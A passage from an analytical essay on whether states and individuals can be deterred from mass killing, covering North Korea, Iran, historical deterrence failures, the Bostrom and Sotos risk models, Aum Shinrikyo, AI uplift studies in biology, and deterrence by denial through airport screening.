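In 2003 North Korea's nuclear programme was much further along than Iraq's, and its leader, Kim Jong Il, was at least as hard to predict as Saddam, yet Washington chose diplomacy. It had considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon in 1994. But North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, so even a war without nuclear weapons would have been terrible, which made *W* in the inequality above too large.

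North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006 and its sixth, probably a hydrogen bomb, in September 2017. By then Kim Jong Un had succeeded his father, and American officials were again talking about preventive war. National security adviser H. R. McMaster publicly questioned whether classical deterrence applied to a regime so brutal to its own people. President Donald Trump told the United Nations that Kim was on a suicide mission. Yong Suk Lee, a senior CIA official, disagreed, describing Kim as a rational actor who wanted to rule for a long time and die in his own bed.

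Kim met Trump in Singapore the following year, and Kim has not used a nuclear weapon. North Korea does attack its neighbours in smaller ways. In 2010 it sank a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors, and shelled an island, killing four people. As in the Soviet case, these attacks stayed below the level at which its leaders expected a war. The brutality McMaster pointed to was a poor guide to whether Kim could be deterred, since a ruler may murder his subjects to stay in power, and wanting to stay in power gives him something to lose.

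### Iran

Some observers conclude that Iran's rulers might welcome a war that destroyed their own country, because they belong to a branch of Islam that honours martyrs and awaits the return of a messianic figure, the Hidden Imam. The analyst Andrew Grotto examined this idea in *Is Iran a Martyr State* (2009). At the time, Israel's ambassador to Washington said that some Israeli experts believed Iran's leaders might sacrifice half of their people to destroy Israel. The Center for American Progress recounts a later exchange in which Ron Paul, an American politician, pointed out that the United States had tolerated a nuclear-armed Soviet Union. Congressman Allen West replied that this kind of deterrence was "out the window with Iran".

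*Iran Still Isn't a Martyr-State*, in The American Conservative, reports that Grotto found nothing like evidence for the claim that martyrdom governs Iranian policy. *How Does Religion Really Influence Iranian Nuclear Policy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls the idea one of the "most enduring myths" about the country. The claim has some basis, since Iran sent waves of lightly armed volunteers, many of them teenagers, against Iraqi positions in the 1980s. But its leaders were willing to sacrifice other people's lives, and in 1988 they accepted a ceasefire that the supreme leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, compared to drinking poison.

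Iran also gave up its secret weapons project in 2003. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) attributes that decision to international pressure and the risk of attack. From then on, Iran followed a strategy called hedging, which means being able to build a bomb quickly without building one. By October 2023 it could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks.

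Iran's leaders hoped that being able to build nuclear weapons quickly would protect them. During the regional war that followed the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, they threatened for the first time to build such weapons if their enemies crossed certain lines. As Israel wore down their allies and defences in 2024, they came to see the nuclear programme as a target. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability*, they quietly moved closer to a bomb without rushing to build one, and tried to calm the region. Leaders who wanted martyrdom would have had little reason to worry about provoking an attack.

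In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a war that lasted 12 days. Iran fired missiles at Israel, gave warning before it struck an American base in Qatar, and accepted a ceasefire. A few weeks later Quillette's *Atomic Jihad* (2025) again described Iran's leaders as people who saw martyrdom as "a sacred calling".

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The Indian Express' *The status of Iran's nuclear programme* reported that Trump said the aim was to eliminate "imminent threats". His envoy had claimed that Iran was probably a week away from having bomb-making material, but independent experts rejected this. Even if the envoy had been right, having the material would not have meant that Iran was about to attack, so this was a preventive war that its leaders described in the language of pre-emption.

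The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired back at Israel and American bases in the Gulf and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil and gas passes. In June the two sides agreed on a preliminary deal that put off the nuclear question for 60 days. American intelligence estimated that Iran still needed less than a year to build a bomb, the same estimate as after the 2025 strikes, according to Geo News' *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran* (2026).

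The strikes may have increased the danger they were meant to remove. Hindustan Times' *Iran nuclear program* (2026) reports that Khamenei's death strengthened the hardliners, who began calling openly for a bomb. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's U.S.-Iran Ceasefire Deal Is a Costly Return to Prewar Conditions* (2026) argues that Iran now has new reason to believe that only a nuclear weapon would have deterred its attackers. The case for the war is that it destroyed many Iranian missiles, ships and air defences, so Iran is weaker whatever its intentions.

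By November 2026 American and Iranian forces were exchanging fire in the Gulf again. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had received no information about Iran's declared nuclear material since June 2025. That material is believed to include about 440 kilograms of uranium close to weapons grade. JNS's *Trump wants 'real deal' with Tehran that is 'acceptable to me'* (2026) reported that on 20 November Trump called the Iranians "crazy" and said he would fight the war again. His vice president, JD Vance, said that a nuclear-armed Iran would use the bomb "as leverage" or kill hundreds of thousands of people. Ordinary nuclear powers also use their weapons as leverage.

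Iran has never had a nuclear weapon, so none of this proves that it would be cautious with one. In the recent wars, its missiles, its allies and its ability to build a bomb failed to deter Israel and the United States, yet neither country is generally called undeterrable.

### Attacks that deterrence was expected to prevent

Governments have also made the opposite mistake of trusting a threat that didn't work. In 1940 the United States kept its Pacific Fleet at Hawaii to restrain Japan, and in 1941 it cut off the oil Japan's navy depended on. On 27 November 1941 Stanley Hornbeck, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that he would give odds of five to one against war with Japan by 15 December. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

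Japan's leaders knew that the American economy was many times larger than theirs. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack, had warned that he could promise success for only six months or a year. But the oil embargo, which was meant to strengthen the threat, led Japan's leaders to expect that they would lose their empire if they did nothing. In the inequality from "Who counts as undeterrable", what Japan stood to lose by holding back (*c*) had become very large, which gave it a reason to defy the threat.

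In 1973 Israel was confident because it had beaten Egypt and Syria in six days in 1967. Its military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could reach Israeli airfields. On 5 October military intelligence still thought war unlikely, and the next day Egypt and Syria attacked. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, planned to seize a strip of land across the Suez Canal, within range of his own air-defence missiles, and to let the shock bring the superpowers into negotiations. He did not expect to defeat Israel and planned a short war, so Israel's advantage in a long one mattered less to him. Egypt lost much of the fighting but recovered the Sinai peninsula through the peace treaty of 1979.

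Argentina's military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, although Britain had nuclear weapons and a much stronger navy. They did not believe Britain would fight for islands 13,000 kilometres away, and Britain had recently announced that it would withdraw its only naval patrol ship from the area. Nobody seriously thought Britain would use a nuclear weapon over the Falklands. A conventional threat might have worked, but Britain had not made one clearly. Britain retook the islands in June, and the Argentine president lost power within days.

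These governments miscalculated or gambled, but none was insane, and a different threat or a better offer might have stopped each of them. Fidel Castro is a harder case. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, he expected an American invasion within days. He wrote to Khrushchev that if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, the Soviet Union should not let them strike first with nuclear weapons and should eliminate the danger forever, however terrible the solution. Khrushchev took this as a request for a nuclear first strike and replied that Cuba would have burned in the war that followed. Castro answered that the Cubans had known they would be annihilated.

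Castro during the Cuban Missile Crisis is the clearest recorded example of a ruler who seemed ready to accept his country's destruction. But he was ready to accept it only if the Americans invaded, and he thought an invasion would doom Cuba anyway. An American threat to destroy Cuba could therefore do little more to deter him, while a promise not to invade could influence him. Kennedy made that promise, which helped to end the crisis. Castro didn't control the warheads, so his resolve was never tested. In 2010 he told an American journalist that, knowing what he knew by then, it had not been worth it.

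### Why governments misjudge each other

The American strategist Keith Payne argued in *Deterrence in the Second Nuclear Age* (1996) and later work that Cold War theorists wrongly assumed any rational opponent would weigh threats much as they did. A leader can reason well from beliefs and goals that his enemies know nothing about, so a threat that seems overwhelming in Washington may not seem so to him. Payne wanted governments to study each opponent's values and decision-making closely, and to build defences in case deterrence failed anyway.

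Payne's critique explains Hornbeck's bet well. It also undermines confident claims that a state is beyond deterrence, because anyone who knows too little to predict that a threat will work cannot predict that it will fail either. Since 2001, most scholars of the subject have concluded that deterrence remains useful against rogue states, though few think it is foolproof.

People more readily judge a state irrational when they know little about it. American intelligence called its own evidence on China's nuclear programme "fragmentary" in 1960, and Kennedy formed his view of a nuclear China before anyone had studied how it would behave. Ordinary voters know even less. *Seizing Nuclear Tehran* (Therme, Egeland and Taha, 2022) reports that 41 per cent of Europeans correctly said that Britain had nuclear weapons, while a larger share wrongly believed that Iran did.

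Leaders also have reasons to seem reckless. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) that appearing fully rational can be a disadvantage when making threats. Suppose a small state threatens to use its one nuclear weapon if a large neighbour invades. The neighbour doubts the threat because carrying it out would lead to the small state's destruction. If the neighbour values conquest at 5 and would lose 100 in a nuclear strike, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation is an expected loss of only 1, so it invades. If the small state's ruler seems unhinged enough for the neighbour to put the chance at 10 per cent, the expected loss is 10 and the neighbour does not invade.

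Richard Nixon called his own version the madman theory. In October 1969 he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert to make Moscow fear what he might do about Vietnam, but the war continued. A 2022 North Korean law makes the threat credible without a mad leader by requiring the country's forces to launch nuclear weapons automatically if an attack endangers the command that controls them. Iran and Israel each try to appear rational and controlled while leaving enough doubt to unsettle the other, according to the Middle East Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Messaging Campaign*.

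It is dangerous for a state to pretend to be a greater threat than it is, because an enemy who believes the pretence may conclude that waiting is too risky. Saddam Hussein kept alive the suspicion that he had forbidden weapons, partly to frighten Iran, and by doing so he helped persuade the United States to overthrow him.

People who already want a war have a further reason to believe that the enemy cannot be deterred. Voters could see the cost of containing Iraq, but most would have hesitated to invade a country merely because it might be dangerous one day. Claiming that Saddam could not be deterred ruled out containment as an alternative to war. Many who made this claim were sincere, but it was hard to disprove beforehand, and the war made it impossible to test.

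### A short and selected record

The Soviet Union, China and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war. Since their first tests, 77 years have passed for the Soviet Union and Russia, 62 for China and 20 for North Korea, or 159 altogether. A statistical rule of thumb holds that after *n* independent trials without an event, it's reasonable to be 95 per cent confident that its chance in each trial is below 3/*n*. Here that limit is about 1.9 per cent a year for each state. If the true risk were that high, the chance that at least one of the three would use a nuclear weapon within a decade would be more than 40 per cent, so the record is consistent with a very high risk as well as a low one.

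The true uncertainty is larger, because the years are not independent and the states differ. Iraq and Iran cannot be counted, since neither got a bomb and both were attacked. The sample is also biased towards reassuring outcomes, because if the Cuban crisis had ended in nuclear war, few historians might have survived to include it.

Predictions that the Soviet Union, China and North Korea would attack regardless of the consequences have so far been wrong. They were based mostly on those states' ideology, cruelty and frightening speeches. People who trusted in deterrence in 1941, 1973 and 1982 were also wrong, because they paid too little attention to what the other side expected to lose by doing nothing and to how limited a victory it needed.

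The first group's mistakes are a reason to doubt anyone who says that a particular person is undeterrable. They are much weaker evidence that no such people exist, because states are easier to deter than lone attackers. A state has territory that an enemy can strike, and its rulers usually want to leave something to their successors. They also need other people to carry out their orders. The American Conservative argues in the case of Iran that many others in a modern state would refuse to let its leader launch a disastrous first strike.

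Rulers have also been through a kind of selection. To get a nuclear weapon, a ruler has to win power, survive rivals for years and keep thousands of scientists and soldiers at work, which someone indifferent to his own survival is unlikely to manage. A person who could make an equally destructive weapon alone would not have been through this selection.

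## How many people could and would cause mass death

Analysts can study the rulers of nuclear-armed states one at a time, but they cannot do that for everyone who might one day be able to make an equally destructive weapon alone. Claims about such people therefore rest on estimates of how many people could cause mass death and what share of the general population would be willing to. Multiplying the two estimates gives the number who both could and would, if ability and willingness are unrelated.

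### One person in a million

Bostrom assumes that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to destroy a city if it were easy. Even if only one person in a billion would do it, a population of eight billion would include eight such people on average, and the chance that it included none would be about 0.03 per cent.

Bostrom's own figure is a thousand times higher. He calls it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an undeterrable apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He supports this with no survey, count or historical rate, only a note comparing users of easy nuclear weapons with malicious hackers, some of whom have cut off city services to extort money. Hacking shows that greed, politics and curiosity can lead people to harm strangers on a large scale, but Bostrom concedes that the group willing to use nuclear weapons is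 "surely much smaller".

His argument about easy nukes would still hold if the figure were much lower. If it takes 300 people, each destroying one city, to devastate civilisation, then one willing person in 27 million is enough, as long as everyone has the means. The argument is much weaker when few people have them. If one person in a million is willing, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that a group of 10,000 specialists contains anyone willing.

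American mass shootings offer a rough check, because guns are easy to get there. The database of public mass shootings described in "Who counts as undeterrable" lists 172 attackers over 54 years. The population averaged about 260 million over that period, so about one person in 80 million committed a public mass shooting each year. Over 60 years of adult life, that comes to roughly one person in 1.4 million.

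This is close to Bostrom's figure, but the match is partly luck. Many of these attackers had a grudge against a particular school or workplace and might not have wanted to destroy a city. Other people might destroy a city from a distance but could not shoot anyone face to face. The United States also has far more of these attacks than other rich countries. One in a million is a reasonable guess, but the true figure could be ten times higher or a hundred times lower.

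### The Sotos model

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, treated the danger as a risk that every capable person poses every year. Let *E* be the number of people able to end civilisation, and *P* the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The chance that a particular person does not do it this year is 1 − *P*. If these people act independently, the chance that none of them does it in *y* years is 1 − *P* multiplied by itself *E* × *y* times:

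(1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*)

The median survival time is the value of *y* at which this chance falls to one half. Taking logarithms gives *E* × *y* × ln(1 − *P*) = ln(0.5), which is about −0.7. When *P* is tiny, ln(1 − *P*) is almost exactly −*P*, so

*y* ≈ 0.7 / (*E* × *P*)

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) gives an example in which 3,000 molecular biologists know how to end civilisation and each has a one-in-a-million chance (*P*) of doing so in any year. Civilisation's median survival time is then 231 years. It falls to 23 years with 30,000 such people and to about 3.85 years with 180,000, when the chance of civilisation lasting 30 years is less than 0.5 per cent. The table shows how the median changes with *P*.

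| Capable people | One in a million a year | One in 10 million a year | One in 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 2,310 years | 23,100 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 231 years | 2,310 years |
| 180,000 | 3.85 years | 38.5 years | 385 years |

Sotos thinks one in a million a year is probably too low. In the 2019 paper he used a database of biomedical publications to estimate how many people have the skills. Even with optimistic assumptions about their behaviour, he estimated civilisation's median survival time as decades to centuries.

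Sotos and Bostrom both use the figure of one in a million, but Bostrom means the share of people who are willing, while Sotos means a risk that each person runs every year. Among 180,000 capable people, Bostrom's share gives an average of 0.18 willing ones, so there is only about a one in six chance that the group contains any. Sotos's annual risk adds up over a 40-year career to one person in 25,000, which is 40 times Bostrom's minimum. Putting Bostrom's number into Sotos's formula therefore makes the danger look far more immediate than Bostrom's claim implies.

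Such a rate can be estimated for airline pilots, since nearly all of them could kill a planeload of people. Investigators have attributed at least four airliner crashes since 1982 to a pilot's deliberate act, including the Germanwings crash of 2015, and disagreed about two more. If there were about 200,000 airline pilots on average over that time, there was roughly one such crash for every two million pilot-years. That is half of Sotos's rate, in a profession that screens its members' health. But most of these pilots seem to have wanted to die and not cared who died with them, and far fewer people may be willing to kill everyone they know.

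The model allows some people to be more dangerous than others. Someone three times as likely as the others to end civilisation counts as three people, and Sotos shows that this works as long as nobody's yearly chance is above about 10 per cent. His most extreme case is a hostile superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than people, with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year. It counts as 50,000 of his molecular biologists. A handful of very dangerous people could therefore account for most of the risk from a large profession, in which case the profession's size would be a poor guide to the danger.

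### Cooper's answer to the Fermi paradox

Sotos offered his model partly as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of other civilisations in a universe with so many planets. Half of the remaining civilisations die out in each median survival time, so only about one in 10²⁴ is left after 80 of these periods. A short median would therefore explain why we have seen no others.

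*Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), by Joshua Cooper, had already proposed a similar answer. Cooper argues that computers good enough to design rockets are also good enough to work out a species' own genetic chemistry. He concludes that any species that learns to travel in space will learn, at almost the same time, to design a disease that could wipe it out, and that some individual will then release one.

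In Sotos's terms, Cooper claims that *E* × *P* quickly becomes large for every species, but that depends on the numbers. With 3,000 capable people, each with a one-in-a-billion chance a year, the median survival time is 231,000 years, which might be long enough to settle other planets. Sotos's formula can be used to work out how dangerous people would have to be for Cooper's explanation to hold. The silence is weak evidence for either model, because life or intelligence may be rare.

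### Independence and steady rates

Sotos's formula treats each person's decision as independent of everyone else's. Bostrom, however, expects that one nuclear attack on a city would give other people the idea. Mass shooters study earlier mass shooters. Imitation would make attacks cluster, so the average rate would understate the danger just after an attack. A failed attack could instead make later ones less likely, by frightening governments into taking precautions.

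A more important kind of dependence comes from not knowing *P*, because a mistake about it would apply to all the capable people at once. Suppose there are 180,000 of them. If *P* is certainly one in a million, civilisation has a 2.7 per cent chance of surviving for 20 years. If *P* is equally likely to be two in a million or zero, the average is the same, but the chance of survival is 50 per cent, nearly all of it from the possibility that *P* is zero. Confident predictions of early collapse therefore depend on being confident about *P*, which nobody has measured.

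The model also keeps *E* and *P* constant, although Sotos expects *E* to grow as biology and computing advance. If 3,000 people have the ability now and *P* is one in a million, the median survival time is 231 years, but it falls to about 25 if the number of people doubles every five years. The danger could therefore be low today and still grow alarmingly fast. Defences can improve as well, and better vaccines or faster detection of outbreaks would make it harder for anyone to end civilisation.

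### Whether repression adds to the apocalyptic residual

*P* could also rise for political reasons. Ćirković objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people. He proposes that totalitarian governments and ideologies turn a significant share of the residual's members against humanity, and calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye is an astrophysicist who watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. Years later, she despises humanity so much that she invites an alien civilisation to invade.

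If he is right, mass surveillance could create some of the people it is meant to catch. Stronger policing would make a society more oppressive, oppression would produce more people who want to destroy it, and the state would respond with still more policing. If a surveillance programme stopped half of all attacks but doubled the number of people who attempted them, as many attacks would succeed as before, and everyone would have lost some freedom.

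Ćirković argues from the novel and from writing on totalitarianism, and he has no data on mass killers. The cases in "Who counts as undeterrable" do not fit his theory well. Aum Shinrikyo grew up in democratic Japan, and Kaczynski, Bartkus and the Columbine killers were American. This isn't decisive, because dictatorships may hide such cases or stop them early. A study of British voters by Stevens and Banducci (2022) gives his theory somewhat better support. According to *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026), a review of research on who might cause a global catastrophe, the study suggests that extreme beliefs spread when people feel threatened. But very few people with extreme beliefs ever kill anyone.

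The possibility that surveillance creates enemies could be a strong objection to it in Sotos's model, but is a fairly weak one in Bostrom's. In Sotos's formula, doubling *P* halves the median survival time. Bostrom estimated that halving the apocalyptic residual would remove only 5 to 10 per cent of the risk, and by the same reasoning doubling it would add about as little.

### Attempts that fail

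Sotos's *P* is the chance that a person ends civilisation, so it should already allow for failed attempts, but it is easy to use the chance that a person tries instead. Suppose that one capable person in a million tries each year, and that the attack takes ten steps, each with an even chance of success. Only one attempt in 1,024 then succeeds. With 180,000 capable people, the median survival time is about 3,900 years, compared with 3.85 if every attempt succeeded. If technology cuts the number of steps to three, one attempt in eight succeeds and the median falls to 31 years.

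The number of steps also affects who is most likely to succeed. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a biological attack as a chain of steps, with a few powerful actors and many weak ones. In their model, a powerful actor is the likely culprit if an attack happens, even though weak actors are far more common. They also found that weak actors can quickly become the likelier culprits as the number of steps falls.

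When a task has fewer steps, amateurs can account for a larger share of the successes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a government laboratory has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step, an amateur has a 30 per cent chance, and 1,000 amateurs try for every laboratory that does. With ten steps, the laboratory has about 59 times as many expected successes as all the amateurs together. With three steps, the amateurs have about 37 times as many as the laboratory.

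Failed attempts leave survivors to record them, so history gives some evidence of how common they are. With 180,000 capable people and *P* at one in a million, there would be 0.18 successes a year on average. If one attempt in ten succeeded, there would be about 16 failures every ten years. There is no public record of anyone deliberately releasing an engineered germ to start a pandemic. A few attempts may have stayed secret, but 16 in a decade would be hard to miss. Either far fewer than 180,000 people have the ability today, or those who have it are much less dangerous than the model assumes.

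### Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes

Aum Shinrikyo made the best-documented attempt by a private group to produce weapons of mass destruction. The sect had about 10,000 members in Japan, a great deal of money and several members with scientific training, and the police barely interfered with it for years. In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and colleagues reconstructed its biological and chemical programmes, partly from interviews with imprisoned members.

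From 1990 the sect repeatedly tried to spread germs or biological toxins in and around Tokyo, but it is not thought to have killed anyone this way. Its members lacked the practical skill to make an effective weapon and a good way of spreading it, and they kept trying without understanding why their attacks had failed. They did better with chemical weapons, which Danzig and colleagues judge to have been easier for them. Their sarin attack in Matsumoto in June 1994 killed eight people. But the sect could not make as much sarin as it wanted, and the batch it used on the Tokyo subway the next year was impure and hastily made.

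Governments have also struggled to develop biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book on the subject examines the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum. According to a summary on Eukaryote Writes Blog, all of them produced few military results for what they spent, largely because of how they were organised. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of experienced people, and secrecy stops them from learning from each other. Secrecy also makes it easier for junior managers to mislead their superiors about progress. The blogger had not checked the historical claims. Programmes with few military results can still do harm, as in 1979, when an accidental release from a Soviet military plant killed more than 60 people.

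These failures are good evidence that wanting to cause mass death does not make someone able to. They are weaker evidence about the future, because the Japanese sect was working in the early 1990s, before much of modern genetic engineering existed. Danzig and colleagues were not reassured by the sect's record and compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but some are loaded.

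Even Aum may not have wanted to destroy humanity. FJehn reports that the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the subway attack and concluded that they expected to survive a coming war and hold power in Japan afterwards. If so, the sect is one of the groups Torres describes as hoping to live in the aftermath. It could still have tried to start a war that killed hundreds of millions of people.

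### Terrorists and human survival

Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, ask whether terrorists could wipe out humanity or cause a worldwide collapse of civilisation. They agree with Bostrom about willingness, and think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people would decide to exterminate humanity. But they point out that exterminating humanity is currently much harder for an individual than for a group, and that the members of a group usually have to share a motive.

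If an attack needs five willing specialists and each specialist has a one-in-a-million chance of being willing, the chance that five chosen at random are all willing is one in 10³⁰. Willing people can only come together through something that selects them, such as an ideology or a sect, and few ideologies call for the end of humanity. A group also has to recruit, and the people it approaches may inform on it. *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, an article by Kallenborn and Ackerman for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, describes RISE, a Chicago group in the 1970s that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few environmentally minded revolutionaries. The police arrested its two leaders in 1972, after people the leaders had tried to recruit informed on them.

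Multiplying *E* by *P* also assumes that capable people are as likely as anyone else to want mass death. They may be less likely, because someone who has trained for ten years usually has a career to lose, colleagues who would notice strange behaviour and an employer who checks backgrounds. If these things made specialists a tenth as likely as other people to try to cause mass death, the median survival time would be ten times as long. But motive and skill can go together, as they did in Aum's laboratories and, if the US Justice Department is right about Bruce Ivins, in the anthrax attacks of 2001. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found in *Engineers of Jihad* (2016) that engineers were heavily over-represented among violent Islamists. Someone determined to cause mass death can also study to become capable of it.

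Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways terrorists might end humanity. The first is to attack directly or trick nuclear-armed states into fighting each other. The second is to sabotage an effort to prevent some other catastrophe, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. The third is an ordinary attack that distracts or weakens governments so much that they fail to deal with another danger. Sabotage takes only modest skill, but it would end humanity only if an asteroid or something equally dangerous was already coming and nobody could repair the damage in time. For a direct attack, engineered disease is the only existing technology that Kallenborn and Ackerman consider even plausibly within terrorists' reach, and experts disagree about how soon the remaining obstacles will disappear.

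They conclude that terrorists' ambition to destroy humanity has "vastly outweighed their capability", and that the danger is extremely low in the near to medium term. This doesn't settle Bostrom's question, because the devastation he defines is far easier to cause than extinction or a worldwide collapse.

Some people who take biological risk more seriously agree that ability is the main obstacle. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that bioterrorism has been rare and mostly ineffective. It says this is because the technology has been too hard to use, and that many people and groups would cause a catastrophe if they could. We can't tell from the historical record who is right about their number, because as long as few people are able to cause mass death, the record looks much the same whether ten people in the world would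 do it or ten thousand.

### AI and biological capability

Artificial intelligence could change this if it gave unskilled people the knowledge that Aum lacked. Language models answer questions about biology well, but making a weapon also takes laboratory skill, and it is unclear how much of that skill written answers can replace.

A randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks resembling some of the work needed to make a virus. About 5.2 per cent of the AI group (about four people) completed the core series, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group (about five people). The difference was not statistically significant.

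The trial doesn't show that AI was useless, because so few people finished that only a very large effect would have been visible. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI got in the way, to 2.62 times. The participants also used models from mid-2025.

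The effect was much larger on written problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, another study from February 2026, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison. Together, the two studies suggest that knowledge has become easier for beginners to get than practical skill.

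AI developers express more concern. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) treats that model as "High" capability in biology, the level at which the company assumes a model could give a novice meaningful help. OpenAI does this as a precaution and does not claim to have shown that novices succeed with the model. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judges that the model does not cross the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Developers know their models best, but they are assessing their own products, and few outsiders can repeat their tests.

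AI's effect on these numbers depends heavily on whom it helps. Helping well-resourced experts makes their attacks more likely to succeed, but there are not many of them. Turning novices into capable attackers increases *E*, and there are millions of potential novices. Sotos predicted in 2021 that specialised software would spread the ability to do harm well before anyone built a superintelligence.

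Others think this emphasis on amateurs is a mistake. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who helped build the risk-chain model. They say that work on AI and biology is "overly focused" on a lone attacker with a virus and neglects states and terrorist groups. Nelson's model supports this as long as an attack takes many steps, but the balance would shift towards amateurs if AI removed enough of those steps. No comparable laboratory trial of a 2026 AI model seems to have appeared by October of that year, so the best evidence about novices comes from AI models that were then more than a year old.

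## Deterring an attack by making it likely to fail

Deterrence by denial can work on some people who do not care about punishment, because they may still care whether the attack succeeds. Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, point out that it also depends less on attribution than punishment does. A lock discourages a burglar whether or not the police could trace him, and it still gets in his way if he tries to break in.

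### Snyder's distinction

The distinction between punishment and denial comes from the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, who set it out in a short study in 1959 and again in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). He wanted to know how to keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe. The Western allies could threaten to destroy Soviet cities with nuclear weapons, which is punishment, or keep enough troops in Europe to block an advance, which is denial.

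Snyder also distinguished deterrence, which works on an enemy's intentions, from defence, which reduces his ability to do damage. An army that could block an invasion may persuade the enemy not to come, and it can fight him if he does. The threat of nuclear retaliation may also deter him, but retaliating cannot save a city he has already destroyed.

In *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Yamashita compares the threat to punish an attacker with the threat to resist him. Punishment would hurt the attacker far more, but he has more reason to doubt it, because a government that destroyed Soviet cities would expect to lose its own and might hesitate. Troops under attack will almost certainly shoot back, so the attacker can count on resistance, though it will do him less harm. He can also estimate his losses from resistance fairly well by counting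 tanks and soldiers, whereas to estimate the harm from punishment he must guess whether another government would dare to carry it out.

Snyder accepted that the line between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment is not absolutely sharp. Troops who block an attack also punish the attacker by killing its soldiers. A small American force in Germany, too weak to stop an invasion, could still make nuclear retaliation more likely, because an American president could hardly ignore its destruction.

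### Dying for nothing

An attacker who expects to die has little to fear from a court, but he can give his life only once. *Discouraging Terrorism*, a National Academies panel's report written after the September 2001 attacks, concluded that terrorists value their own lives except when they have decided that their salvation or cause justifies suicide. For someone willing to die for a cause, an attack that will probably fail does not justify suicide.

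Let *w* be the chance, as the attacker sees it, that the attack will work, *v* the value he puts on success, and *k* what the attempt costs him whether or not it works, which may include his life. Let *u* be the value of the best thing he could do instead, such as giving up, waiting or attacking something else. He attacks when

*w* × *v* − *k* > *u*

Suppose a man values a successful attack at 100, his own life at 30, and giving up, his only alternative, at nothing. The attack will kill him whether or not it succeeds. With a 90 per cent chance of success, its expected value is 90, which is more than the 30 he would lose, so he attacks. With a 20 per cent chance, its expected value is only 20, so he does not. The lower chance of success deters him without any threat of prison, even though he is as willing to die as before.

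An attacker may do better by waiting than by attacking now or giving up. If his chance of success is 50 per cent today, attacking now is worth 20 to him. If he expects the guards to grow careless and his chance to rise to 80 per cent next year, waiting is worth 50, minus an allowance for the risk that the police catch him first. Strong defences may therefore postpone an attack instead of preventing it, and during that year a postponed attack looks the same as a prevented one.

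The reasoning fails for two kinds of attacker. One believes that God rewards martyrs whether or not their bombs go off, so his reward doesn't depend on *w*. The other wants to die anyway, so *k* is zero or negative and even a small chance of success is enough to make him attack.

Attackers may also succeed more easily than the defender thinks. *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial* (Kirchofer, 2017) builds on the work of the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin, who argues that small achievements such as revenge and publicity sustain terrorist groups even when they never come near their political aims. A bomb that kills nobody can still get a group on the news.

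### Airport screening and hijackings

The best evidence for denial comes from American airports. Hijackers seized or tried to seize 124 American airliners from 1968 to 1972. Many wanted a free trip to Cuba, and later ones wanted ransom. On 5 January 1973 the government made airlines search all passengers and their hand luggage for weapons. There was one hijacking that year and ten in the next three years.

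In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, the economist William Landes tried to work out how much of the fall in hijackings was due to the searches. Using data from before 1973, he estimated how hijackings responded to the chance of arrest, the chance of prison and the length of sentences. He then forecast how many there would have been without screening if the chance of arrest had stayed at its 1972 level. His forecast was 41 to 60 more hijackings by late 1976 than the 11 that occurred, so the new measures seem to have prevented about four in five.

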